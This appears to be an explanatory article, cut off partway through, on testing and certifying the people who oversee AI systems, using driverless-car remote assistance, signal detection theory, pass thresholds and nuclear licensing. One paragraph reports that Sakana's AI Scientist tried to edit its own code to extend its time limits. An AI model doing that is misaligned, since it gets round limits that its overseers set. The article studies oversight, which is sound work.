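# Certifying the people who monitor AI systems: simulator tests, pass thresholds and refresher schedules

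## What a certificate for an AI overseer is meant to show

Organisations that use an AI system in a risky setting often appoint an overseer, a person who monitors the system and can reject its output, take over from it or stop it. Certification means testing overseers before they start, retesting them at intervals, and giving the work only to those who pass. Nuclear plant operators and airline pilots have been certified this way for decades. Such schemes are new for AI overseers, and in the American driverless-car industry each employer largely writes its own. The practical questions are what a test can show about a person, how high to set the pass threshold, how soon overseers need retesting, and whether people who pass handle real failures better.

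### One overseer's job

Remote support of driverless cars is a useful example because the companies have described it publicly. In a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo (2026) said it had over 3,000 cars and about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any moment. When a car's driving software encounters an ambiguous scene, it sends a request to an agent, who views the scene on a screen and usually replies within seconds. The software can use the reply or reject it.

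*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) reviews the competing terms for operating vehicles remotely. Remote monitoring is watching the data a vehicle sends. Remote assistance is giving it information or permission, remote intervention is overriding it with a single command such as a safe stop, and remote driving is steering and braking from a distance. Waymo's agents mostly assist, and the company says they do not watch cars in case something happens. Tesla's operators may also drive the car as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

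On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus in Austin, Texas. The bus was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires, and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident but does not determine its probable cause.

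The agent had to do four things in those few seconds. The first was to notice the lights and the arms in a picture of a street more than a thousand miles away. The second was to work out what they meant, which was harder than it sounds because four other cars had driven past the bus by the time the agent replied, and when everyone keeps moving, it can look as if moving is allowed. The agent then had to decide whether and how to answer, and finally to intervene, which took one word. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight of any AI system as much the same loop, in which people monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then watch what their intervention did.

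Nobody has said publicly which step went wrong in Austin. Senator Markey's staff asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on the letters from Waymo and six other companies. Both explanations look weak. Waymo's foreign-licensed agents work in the Philippines, and this one worked in Michigan. The stop arms stayed out while four cars went by, so a lag of a fraction of a second could hardly have hidden them, though a frozen picture might have. The uncertainty matters for testing because an overlooked sign, a misread scene and a slip of the hand need different remedies, and a test that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish them.

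The software also had trouble at the same spot. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the US road safety regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo had finished installing a fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. An overseer may well have to compensate for a weakness the engineers already know about.

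### Degraded and failure behaviour

An AI system shows *degraded behaviour* when it still works but is less accurate or reliable than its specification requires, often without triggering an alarm. It shows *failure behaviour* when it gives a wrong or dangerous output, or stops performing its function. A degraded system fails more often, but the failures occur one output at a time, and each can look like ordinary bad luck.

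Gaube and colleagues use the example of an AI tool that estimates the probability of bleeding in each head scan. If a hospital changed its scanner and the tool's accuracy fell from 97 to 95 per cent, a radiologist who reads a hundred scans a week would encounter about five tool errors a week instead of about three. No one could distinguish that change from chance in a week or two, though a safety officer with several months of figures could. It makes little sense to certify the radiologist as able to spot this kind of decline unless the hospital also supplies those figures.

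A different problem is a confident wrong output, such as a very low probability for a scan with a real bleed. The tool shows this score in the same typeface and the same place on the screen as its correct results. A busy reader who uses the score to decide how closely to examine each scan will give this one the least attention.

The system also misses some events altogether. In request-driven work such as Waymo's, a hazard that the software does not register produces no request, so no human sees it. Waymo says that its cars send requests even when the software could confidently proceed, which makes such misses less likely but still possible. People overseeing software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer can miss problems too. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a research system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments ran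 past their time limit in testing, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiments faster. Someone who read only the finished result would have found little wrong with it.

Finally, the overseer's screen can be at fault. According to Markey's office, pictures from Motional's cars take about 300 milliseconds to reach the agent, and May Mobility gave 500 milliseconds as its worst case. At 35 mph, the speed limit on the Austin street, a car covers nearly eight metres in half a second. Reading the scene and replying adds a good deal more. The picture can also freeze, and a frozen picture of a quiet road can pass for a live one until someone questions why nothing is moving.

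### Why people miss them

Faults are rare. If, hypothetically, one output in a thousand is faulty (a rate testers call the *prevalence*) and an overseer handles 200 outputs a shift, a fault appears about once in five shifts. A system with a much higher fault rate would probably not be in service.

Because the system is nearly always right, people stop checking it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or to miss what it fails to report, without checking. This is understandable, because on most days skipping the check saves time and doesn't change the results. Passi and Singh conclude that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one. They argue this from fieldwork in a biology laboratory and do not measure it, but their logic is hard to fault.

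People also detect a smaller share of signals as a watch goes on, a decline called the *vigilance decrement*. Gaube and colleagues count long passive monitoring among the tasks for which people are poorly suited. May Mobility gives its remote agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, rosters its specialists for 12-hour shifts with breaks. The comparison is a little unfair, since answering occasional requests takes less sustained attention than watching a screen without pause, but it does show how little employers agree about what a person can sustain.

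The last difficulty is responding well once someone has noticed a problem. Automation takes over the routine work that would otherwise have kept overseers' skills up, so they intervene rarely and in the hardest cases. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stranded car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 no one had used it outside training. Tesla's operators have used theirs, with mixed results. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, which draws on the trade site Electrek, lists collisions with a fence, a construction barrier, a tree stump, a parked car and a dumpster, all after a remote operator had taken control. The four with a reported speed happened at 9 mph or less. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over, so the crash rate is unknown. Still, these operators knew the car needed help, and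 the problem arose when they tried to help.

### Training, examinations, tests and certificates

People in the industry use the following terms loosely, but the differences between them matter. *Training* is teaching and practice. A *knowledge examination* tests whether candidates can state the rules and the system's limits. A *simulator test* scores what they do in an imitation of the job. A *certificate* is a decision by an employer or a regulator, based on such results, that a candidate may do the work. *Requalification* is the periodic retraining and retesting that a person must pass to keep the certificate.

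Waymo's programme has all of these. New agents attend lectures, shadow colleagues, take knowledge assessments and practise on replays of recorded events. They then take a certification test for each type of request, and their accounts unlock only the tools for which they have passed. If an agent makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws certification until the agent has had remedial training. All agents must also take recertification training every six months. May Mobility scores trainees on knowledge and simulator performance against standard rubrics, then moves them to live vehicles on closed roads, and later to public roads under supervision. Tesla operators need a passing score and a team lead's sign-off. Neither Tesla nor Waymo, which uses the term "mastery", gives a numerical passing score.

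Waymo also had an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audit the programme in 2025. The auditors confirmed that it follows the industry's best-practice guide, but that does not establish whether the agents catch failures.

Similarly, someone can complete a course without being able to do the job. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, points out that the EU's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training. Competence is harder to document than training. For people who supervise crewless ships from the shore, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) recommends basing certification on demonstrated competence, not on course completion alone. A knowledge exam is only partial evidence of competence, because an agent who can recite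 the rule about stop arms may still fail to notice one.

### What a simulator allows

If one output in a thousand is faulty and an overseer checks 200 outputs a shift, an employer would wait about 150 shifts to see how the overseer handles thirty faults. A simulator can present thirty in an afternoon. The examiner knows the right answer to each, can give every candidate the same faults, and puts nobody in danger. The review of crewless shipping lists conditions that such a test should include: degraded sensors, delayed communications, several vessels to supervise at once, and an emergency handover.

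In a simulator, unlike in live traffic, an examiner can also stop the scene and question people about what they had understood up to that moment. Researchers call this "freeze and probe". Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) tried a looser version in *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles*. They showed ten people eight driving videos and, when each one stopped, had them describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. The study aimed to catalogue what viewers pick up from a video feed. Ten people are enough for that, but far too few to set a standard. Still, the method addresses the question that Austin left open, since it can distinguish a candidate who never saw the stop arms from one who saw them and drew the wrong conclusion.

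Simulator exercises tend to draw on past events. Waymo builds them from recorded events, and May Mobility turns live sessions that its agents could have handled better into new simulations. This is sensible, but it means candidates practise on failures that someone has already caught.

Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that the workplace will let someone do the job. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring fails if the relevant information is hidden, late or scattered across systems, and that intervention fails if the person lacks the authority or the means. Passi and Singh make the same point about pause buttons, which don't help a user who cannot tell when to press them. So a pass applies to a person using a particular set of tools and version of the AI system. Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its remote staff additional training when the tools change or the service area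 grows, and the same reasoning would apply to retesting them.

### Three claims in one certificate

An employer who certifies an overseer is making three claims at once:

1. This person can recognise failures when tested.
2. This person will recognise them on an ordinary shift.
3. This person will still be able to do so months from now.

Simulator scores are direct evidence about the first claim if the examiner measures both the *detection rate*, the share of faults that the candidate recognises, and the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs that the candidate treats as faulty. Both are needed because a candidate who flags every output as faulty has a perfect detection rate but is useless as an overseer.

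The second claim needs evidence from the job, because candidates in a test know that faults are coming, and they are rested and on their best behaviour. Tesla audits a random selection of its operators' cases and Waymo samples its agents' work, but routine audits seldom include rare faults. If one case in a thousand contains a fault, a random sample of a hundred cases will contain none about nine times out of ten. Better evidence comes from hidden test items, which are artificial faults that an employer slips into normal work, and from studies that follow people after the test to see whether high scorers do better on the job. Investigations of real incidents also help, but they come one at a time and mostly after things have gone badly.

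Evidence for the third claim has to cover a gap in practice, so researchers test people, wait weeks or months, and test them again. Waymo's six-month interval may or may not be a good one, and the company gives no reason for it. To find out how six months affect an overseer's skill, someone has to run the test before the refresher, because a test straight after retraining measures the skill when it is freshest.

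## What a test score measures and how a pass threshold can be justified

Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 10 of them faulty, and an overseer approves them all without looking. The overseer's accuracy is 99 per cent, but every fault gets through. A more careful colleague catches nine of the 10 faults but wrongly rejects 99 of the 990 sound outputs, so the colleague's accuracy is only 90 per cent. An employer who certified people on accuracy would therefore choose the first overseer.

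Accuracy misleads here because sound outputs outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so the score depends almost entirely on how someone treats the sound ones. The colleague's results also have a weakness, since only nine of the 108 rejected outputs were faulty, or eleven false alarms for every fault caught. That rate might be fine if a rejection only leads to a second look, and intolerable if it stops a lorry on a motorway.

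### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Signal detection theory is a mathematical model of how people distinguish two kinds of thing when the evidence is unclear. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as how listeners pick out a tone. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI systems, with a faulty output in place of the tone. The aim is to separate how well a person can detect errors from how readily that person reports them.

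An overseer's decision has four possible results. Rejecting a faulty output is a hit, and approving one is a miss. Rejecting a sound output is a false alarm, and approving one is called a "correct rejection" because the overseer correctly rejects the idea that something is wrong. In the formulas below, H is the detection rate (hits divided by faulty outputs) and F is the false alarm rate (false alarms divided by sound outputs).

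In the model, each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it looks. Faulty outputs look worse on average, but the two groups overlap, since some faults look fine and some sound outputs look odd. The overseer rejects whatever looks worse than a certain level, the *response criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average faulty output and the average sound one, in standard deviations. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas for sensitivity and for the position of the criterion, c:

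d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28. The careful colleague therefore has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A d′ of 0 means that someone cannot tell faulty outputs from sound ones. A person with a negative c rejects outputs readily, while a person with a positive c needs stronger evidence before rejecting one. The sign depends on which answer the researcher counts as a "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which models people deciding whether to take an AI system's advice, a negative c means that a person tends to accept the advice.

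The table shows these measures for each overseer on the same 1,000 outputs. The last three overseers have almost the same sensitivity but differ in how readily they flag an output.

| Overseer | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c | Faults caught (of 10) | Sound outputs rejected (of 990) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
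| Reluctant to reject | 70% | 2% | 2.58 | 0.76 | 7 | 20 | 97.7% |
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 | 9 | 99 | 90.0% |
| Quick to reject | 98% | 30% | 2.58 | −0.76 | 9.8 | 297 | 70.3% |

Accuracy ranks these four people in exactly the reverse order of the faults they catch.

The right response to a poor score depends on whether the problem is sensitivity or criterion. Someone with a low d′ needs practice at recognising faults, while someone with a good d′ and a badly placed criterion needs clearer instructions about when to reject, or a manager who doesn't complain about every false alarm. Stanislaw and Todorov note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion has moved and not because their sensitivity has fallen. They also report that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find colleagues classifying the same X-ray differently,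 partly because their criteria differed. Radiologists later learned to screen all the images with a low criterion and then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one.

d′ is a clean measure of sensitivity only if the impressions from faulty and sound outputs both form bell curves, with the same spread. Yes-or-no answers cannot reveal whether they do. An examiner can find out by asking candidates how sure they are that each output is faulty, say on a scale from 1 to 6, because each step on the scale acts as a separate criterion. Plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every step gives a *receiver operating characteristic* curve. The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guesswork to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that the candidate, shown one faulty and one sound output side by side, would pick out the faulty one. That is a lot of information for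 one extra click per item.

Short tests cause a more awkward problem. A candidate who catches all 20 faults and approves all 20 sound outputs would have an infinite d′, because z(1) is infinite. One common correction adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of faulty and sound outputs. This gives the candidate a d′ of 3.96. But with the same correction, a perfect score on 100 outputs of each kind would give 5.16, so d′ partly reflects the length of the test. For a pass threshold, the two plain rates are easier to explain and less likely to be misread.

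### What a detection rate leaves out

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, with AI systems as the overseers. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see the review that exposed the error. Some recommendations came with an account of the steps the assistant had supposedly taken to check them, and the researchers varied how detailed it was. On average, the models rejected at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations, with or without such an account. But as the account grew more detailed, one model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the good recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. A test that scored only detection would have given that model nearly full marks. The experiment doesn't show how people react to long explanations, but a test of people that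 scored only detection would have the same flaw.

People also differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, analysed seven months of records from 333 airport screeners whose X-ray machines occasionally inserted an artificial weapon into the image of a real cabin bag. When the machine had inserted nothing, one screener never raised an alarm, while another raised one for 19 per cent of bags. A few of those alarms may have been real finds, though surely not enough to explain the gap. Hofer and Schwaninger conclude that detection rates alone are a less valid measure of ability because they partly reflect willingness to raise the alarm.

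Recording false alarms doesn't always show why a detection rate fell. A loss of sensitivity lowers the detection rate and raises the false alarm rate, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that the two explanations look alike when someone raises almost no false alarms to begin with, because that person has no room to raise fewer. A useful test for overseers therefore needs sound outputs that look suspicious. If all the sound outputs are obviously sound, every careful candidate will have a false alarm rate of zero, and the examiner will learn nothing from it.

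The design of the screen can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles and asked whether a certain theme was present. Some saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time, others could explore the system's evidence but saw no recommendation, and a control group had no help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence than the control group to say the theme was present. Those who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their criterion was no steadier. Each person did only 20 puzzles, and word puzzles are very different from control-room work. Still, the result is one more reason to test overseers on the screen they will use at work.

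### Deciding what counts as a fault

To calculate either rate, the examiner must know which outputs are faulty. This is easy to determine for a school bus with flashing lights. But Langer, Baum and Schlicker also count unfair outputs as errors, and an examiner has to choose a standard of fairness before scoring those. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, add that no system can satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once.

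Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, imagine a company that sells software for choosing whom to interview and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It is unclear whether an overseer at the firm that buys the software has to accept the seller's idea of fairness. If not, two competent examiners could mark the same decision differently. Where the standard of fairness is unsettled, examiners can still test whether candidates catch clear violations, but they should keep disputed cases for discussion and leave them out of the score.

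### Deriving a detection rate from tolerated risk

A round-number pass mark, such as the 80 per cent used in American nuclear operators' written examinations, has no obvious connection to risk. An employer can connect the two by deciding how many failures it is prepared to let through.

Let f be the share of outputs that fail, D the overseer's detection rate, and r the largest share of outputs that the employer will allow to fail undetected. The overseer misses a share 1 − D of the failures, so undetected failures make up f × (1 − D) of all outputs. That must not exceed r:

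f × (1 − D) ≤ r, and therefore D ≥ 1 − r/f

If the system fails on 1 per cent of outputs and the employer tolerates undetected failures on 0.1 per cent, the overseer has to detect at least 90 per cent of the failures. Someone still has to choose the tolerated rate, and expressing it as a percentage can make the consequences look less serious than they are. At a million outputs a year, 0.1 per cent is a thousand undetected failures.

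The choice of f matters just as much. The worst failure rate that could plausibly go unnoticed for a while is a safer choice than the rate in the system's specification, because overseers are there partly for the times when the system falls short of that specification. If degradation doubles the failure rate to 2 per cent, an overseer who detects 90 per cent of failures misses failures amounting to 0.2 per cent of outputs, twice the limit. Staying within the limit would take a detection rate of 95 per cent.

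At the other extreme, if f falls to 0.1 per cent, the required detection rate is zero, which implies that the overseer need not be competent. This calculation treats D and f as unrelated, but a lower f may also reduce D. Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that a supervisor's job gets harder as a self-driving car matures and fails less often. Suppose an update halves the failure rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent, but the overseer relaxes and detects 80 per cent of failures instead of 90. Undetected failures make up 0.1 per cent of outputs both before and after the update.

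Frequent failures don't guarantee good detection either. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students (over a third were students) to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They received advice from an AI system whose accuracy fell in steps from 90 per cent to zero. The advice was wrong for all of the last ten recordings, and participants overruled it 58 per cent of the time. They had an extra clue in those recordings, because the researchers had deliberately mismatched the sound and the picture. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had been getting worse.

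The formula also gives every failure the same weight. If 0.9 per cent of outputs have a trivial fault, such as a misspelt street name, and 0.1 per cent have a dangerous one, an overseer who catches every trivial fault and misses every dangerous one still passes with a detection rate of exactly 90 per cent. To prevent this, the employer can set a separate r for each class of failure and work out the detection rate each requires.

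Another assumption is that failures are independent. A bad software update may produce the same error a hundred times in a day, and an overseer who misses it the first time may well miss the other 99. The long-run rate of undetected failures can still be 0.1 per cent, but they arrive in batches of a hundred. Similarly, two overseers who each detect 90 per cent of failures won't necessarily detect 99 per cent between them, because if they took the same training course they may miss the same failures.

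Finally, noticing a failure is of little use if it is too late to stop it. Gaube and colleagues observe that the time between the first cue and the failure limits what an overseer can do. If overseers detect 90 per cent of failures and deal with 90 per cent of those in time, they prevent 81 per cent. The remaining failures mean that 0.19 per cent of outputs do harm, nearly twice the limit in the example. The formula still works if D stands for the share of failures that the overseer both notices and stops in time, but the examiner then has to time the responses and check that they were correct.

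### What misses and false alarms cost

The risk formula sets a minimum for detection and no maximum for false alarms. To find a sensible balance, an employer has to compare what the two mistakes cost. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the standard formula for the best criterion of a person working without an alarm system. In terms of costs it reads:

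β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

Here p is the prevalence of faults, and each cost is how much worse it is to get that kind of output wrong than right. β expresses the criterion as a ratio, so a β of 5 means the overseer should reject an output only if its appearance is at least five times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one. The table shows the best policy for an overseer with a d′ of 2.56 when 1 per cent of outputs are faulty.

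| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best β | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 99 | 30% | 0.1% |
| 10 times | 9.9 | 65% | 1.5% |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.099 | 99% | 35% |

When a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, this overseer does best with a policy that misses seven faults in ten. That policy also gives the overseer's highest possible accuracy, 99.2 per cent, which is one more reason not to use accuracy as the pass mark. Where a miss could kill someone, a false alarm rate of 35 per cent may be acceptable, provided there are enough staff to deal with the alarms.

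The consequences of a decision usually vary from case to case. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, point out that signal detection studies typically ignore this variation, and give the example of a biopsy whose outcome is less predictable for one patient than for another. An employer who isn't sure whether a miss is 50 or 500 times as harmful as a false alarm should work out the threshold for both.

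The formula also implies that a test with too many faulty outputs can overstate how well an overseer will detect faults at work. To save time, an examiner might make half of the test outputs faulty. The term (1 − p)/p then drops from 99 to 1, and the best criterion drops with it. For the overseer in the table for whom a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the sensible policy in the test is to reject on slight suspicion, which gives a detection rate of about 99 per cent and a false alarm rate of 35 per cent. At work, with the same ability, effort and relative harm from each error, the sensible policy gives a detection rate of 65 per cent. Experiments have also found that detection drops when targets are rare.

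An overseer who rejects too many correct recommendations can make results worse than if the AI system had worked alone. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI system together do better than the system alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. In the first ten recordings of their experiment, the AI system was right 90 per cent of the time, but the physicians using it were right only 81 per cent of the time. They must have overruled roughly a tenth to a fifth of its correct recommendations.

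From the definition that compares the pair with the AI system alone, an employer can calculate a ceiling for false alarms. The faults that the overseer catches have to be worth more than the sound outputs that the overseer rejects:

F < D × f/(1 − f) × (cost of a miss)/(cost of a false alarm)

With a failure rate of 1 per cent and a detection rate of 90 per cent, the false alarm rate must stay below 0.9 per cent if a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, and below 18 per cent if a miss is 20 times as harmful. These are break-even points, so a pass threshold should be stricter. They also shift whenever the AI system changes. According to *Beyond AI advice*, people who are about as accurate as the AI system do best with a neutral criterion, and people who are less accurate than the system do better if they accept more of its advice. An overseer whose criterion suited an earlier version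 may therefore reject too much advice from a more accurate one.

### How many faults a test needs

A candidate's score on 20 faults is only an estimate of the detection rate they would have over thousands. If the pass mark is 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, a person whose true detection rate is 70 per cent will pass about 24 per cent of the time by luck, and a person whose true rate is 90 per cent will fail about 4 per cent of the time. If the 70 per cent candidate is allowed three attempts and does not improve between them, the chance of passing at least once rises to 56 per cent.

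The table gives the chance of passing under three rules, if the faults are independent and equally difficult.

| True detection rate | At least 16 of 20 | At least 80 of 100 | All 59 of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 24% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 80% | 63% | 56% | Almost 0% |
| 90% | 96% | Over 99% | 0.2% |
| 95% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 5% |
| 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% | 55% |

A longer test with the same percentage pass mark separates good candidates from weak ones much better, but candidates right at the threshold still have about an even chance of passing.

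The rule in the last column is for an employer who wants to be confident that a person's true detection rate is high, not just their test score. A person whose true rate is 95 per cent has a 0.95 to the power n chance of catching n faults in a row. At 59 faults that chance falls just below 5 per cent, so if a candidate catches all 59, the examiner can say with 95 per cent confidence that their true rate is at least 95 per cent. If the rule allows one miss, the test needs 93 faults. At the same confidence level and with no misses, showing a rate of at least 90 per cent takes 29 faults, and 99 per cent takes 299.

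Requiring candidates to detect all 59 faults will fail many good ones. An overseer who detects 99 per cent of faults will still miss at least one of the 59 about 45 per cent of the time. Employers will have to decide whether turning away capable people is worse than certifying weak ones, and the strict rule may be impractical for a scheme with few applicants.

Showing a candidate 59 faults also takes time. At a realistic prevalence of 1 per cent, the test would contain 5,900 outputs, or about thirty shifts of 200. If one output in ten is faulty, three shifts are enough, but the candidate will be more suspicious than at work. The calculation also assumes that the 59 faults are different problems. Catching 59 versions of the same school bus would not show that a candidate can detect other problems.

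Even a long test is uninformative if the faults are so easy that everyone scores near the top, because an employer cannot tell from the scores who would struggle with a subtler fault. In Hofer and Schwaninger's cabin-baggage study, nearly all the screeners found nearly all the artificial weapons. The correlation between each person's detection rates on odd and even days was only 0.33 with seven months of data, where 1 would mean perfectly repeatable differences between people. Among 74 hold-baggage screeners, who had a harder set of images, the correlation was 0.70 after one month and above 0.9 after six. Difficulty may not fully explain the gap, because the hold-baggage images were also more uniform, with each artificial bomb always appearing in the same position in the same bag.

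### Setting a cut score by expert judgement

The risk formula gives the detection rate an employer needs on the job. But a candidate's test score also depends on how hard the test is, so 90 per cent on an easy test may show less skill than 80 per cent on a hard one. Examiners in other professions use several methods to turn expert judgement into a cut score, the mark that separates a pass from a fail.

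In the *Angoff method*, named after the American testing specialist William Angoff, a panel of experts imagines a candidate who is only just competent. Each panellist estimates the probability that this candidate would get each test item right. The examiner averages the estimates for each item and adds up the averages to get the cut score. For example, if three panellists estimate 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for an item with a frozen video picture, that item contributes 0.8. If the averages for all 20 items add up to 15.7, the cut score is rounded to 16.

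In the *borderline-group method*, examiners judge real candidates instead of imaginary ones. They watch each candidate in the simulator and give an overall verdict of pass, fail or borderline, separately from the detailed score. The cut score is typically the median score of the borderline candidates. This method suits simulator tests because examiners already watch the candidates. However, a small intake may include only three or four borderline candidates, and one unusual score among them can then change the cut score for everyone.

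The *contrasting-groups method* starts with two groups whose competence the employer can judge from other evidence, such as beginners and experienced overseers with good audit records. Both groups take the test, and the examiner sets the cut score where it best separates them, often where the two score distributions cross. Stanislaw and Todorov list staff selection among the uses of signal detection theory, and the same logic applies here. Certifying a weak overseer and turning away a good one are both mistakes, and if certifying a weak one is worse, the examiner should raise the cut score.

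Critics object that all these methods rest on judgement. A different panel, or the same panel using a different method, can produce a different pass mark, and experts often misjudge how hard a task is for someone who is barely competent. The objection is especially strong for AI oversight, because hardly anyone has watched many overseers handle the rare failures of a system that went into service a few months ago. Senior surgeons, by comparison, may have watched hundreds of trainees operate.

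The usual reply is that every pass mark involves a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. It is better for qualified people to make that judgement openly, by a procedure that others can repeat, than for someone to pick a round number. A pass mark is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, since people had to choose it but had reasons for their choice. Employers can also convene a second panel and see how far its answer differs. This is a convincing defence of expert panels in general, but no procedure can supply experience that the panellists lack.

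The risk formula also depends on judgement, since someone has to choose r. It makes sense to use both methods. The employer derives the detection rate it needs from the risk, and the panel judges whether the faults in the test are as varied and difficult as those in service. When the panel has little experience, the employer should start with a strict threshold and revise it as records from the job accumulate.

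A checklist can be complete even if the overseer catches nothing, though some employers will be tempted to use one instead of testing people. Langer, Lazar and Baum give examples of what one might contain, such as that the overseer has received adequate training or that there is a stop button. They accept that proper testing is expensive and that results may not carry over from one setting to another, but they warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

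### Average scores and critical tasks

Suppose a candidate handles 19 of 20 scenarios well but, in the other one, lets the car drive past a school bus that is picking up children. The candidate's average score is 95 per cent, which is above most pass marks. Many examiners would still want to fail this candidate, and a must-pass rule lets them. Under this rule, examiners name certain actions in advance as *critical tasks*. These are actions that are essential to safety and that examiners judge against a fixed limit, such as stopping the car within a set number of seconds. Candidates who fail a critical task fail the test, however well they do on the rest.

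An average score works well when faults are roughly interchangeable. If an overseer misses one mislabelled invoice and catches another, the loss and gain more or less cancel out. When catching other faults can't make up for missing a particular one, a must-pass rule is more suitable. It directly addresses a weakness in the risk formula, which is that a candidate could catch all the trivial faults and none of the dangerous ones.

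But a must-pass rule puts a lot of weight on single performances, so it can fail good overseers and still pass others who have a dangerous weakness. If a test has ten critical tasks and a candidate has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at each, the chance of succeeding at all ten is only 60 per cent. With five critical tasks it is 77 per cent. A candidate who would stop for the school bus only four times in five has an 80 per cent chance of passing a test that includes it once.

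Examiners can reduce both problems by keeping the list of critical tasks short and testing each task several times, in scenes that look different. Three school buses in different streets and weather are better evidence than one, since the candidate who stops four times in five has about an even chance of failing to stop for at least one of them. A capable candidate who makes one mistake can have remedial training and a retest on new scenes, but the number of retests needs a limit, as with any other test.

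A must-pass rule for critical tasks also rewards excessive caution if used on its own. A candidate who stops the car whenever anything looks unusual will never miss a critical stop, but will often block traffic needlessly. The test therefore also needs a minimum detection rate for the remaining faults and a maximum false alarm rate, and candidates should have to meet each requirement separately.

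## How nuclear power, aviation and airport security test their operators

American nuclear reactor operators are a good comparison for AI overseers because automation does much of their urgent work too. In *Single Failures and Nuclear Operator Training*, Lochbaum (2014) explains that designers leave roughly the first ten minutes of a reactor accident to automatic systems. During that time, the operators mainly check that each system has responded correctly.

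The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactor operators individually. A reactor operator works the controls, and a senior reactor operator also directs the crew. Candidates for either licence take a written examination and an operating test. The operating test consists of a walkthrough, in which candidates carry out separate tasks alone, and a simulator test, in which they respond to simulated faults as a crew. The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, usually called NUREG-1021, sets out how examiners should build and grade both parts. Its twelfth revision took effect in March 2022.

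### Building a scenario

A simulator scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes and starts with a shift handover. Some equipment may already be out of service, which may or may not matter later. The scenario writer adds failures of instruments and components, and then a *major transient*, an upset such as a burst steam pipe or the loss of outside power that is large enough to trigger a protective system. At least one more failure has to affect the crew after they start the emergency procedures, and it should change what they need to do.

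In an example from NUREG-1021, a backup feedwater pump runs too fast and shuts down during a routine test. The crew abandons the test and records the pump as inoperable, though it could still run in an emergency. Later the steam generators run low on water, and the other backup pump fails in the same way. The crew now has to reset the first pump by hand, so the earlier fault has become the most important one.

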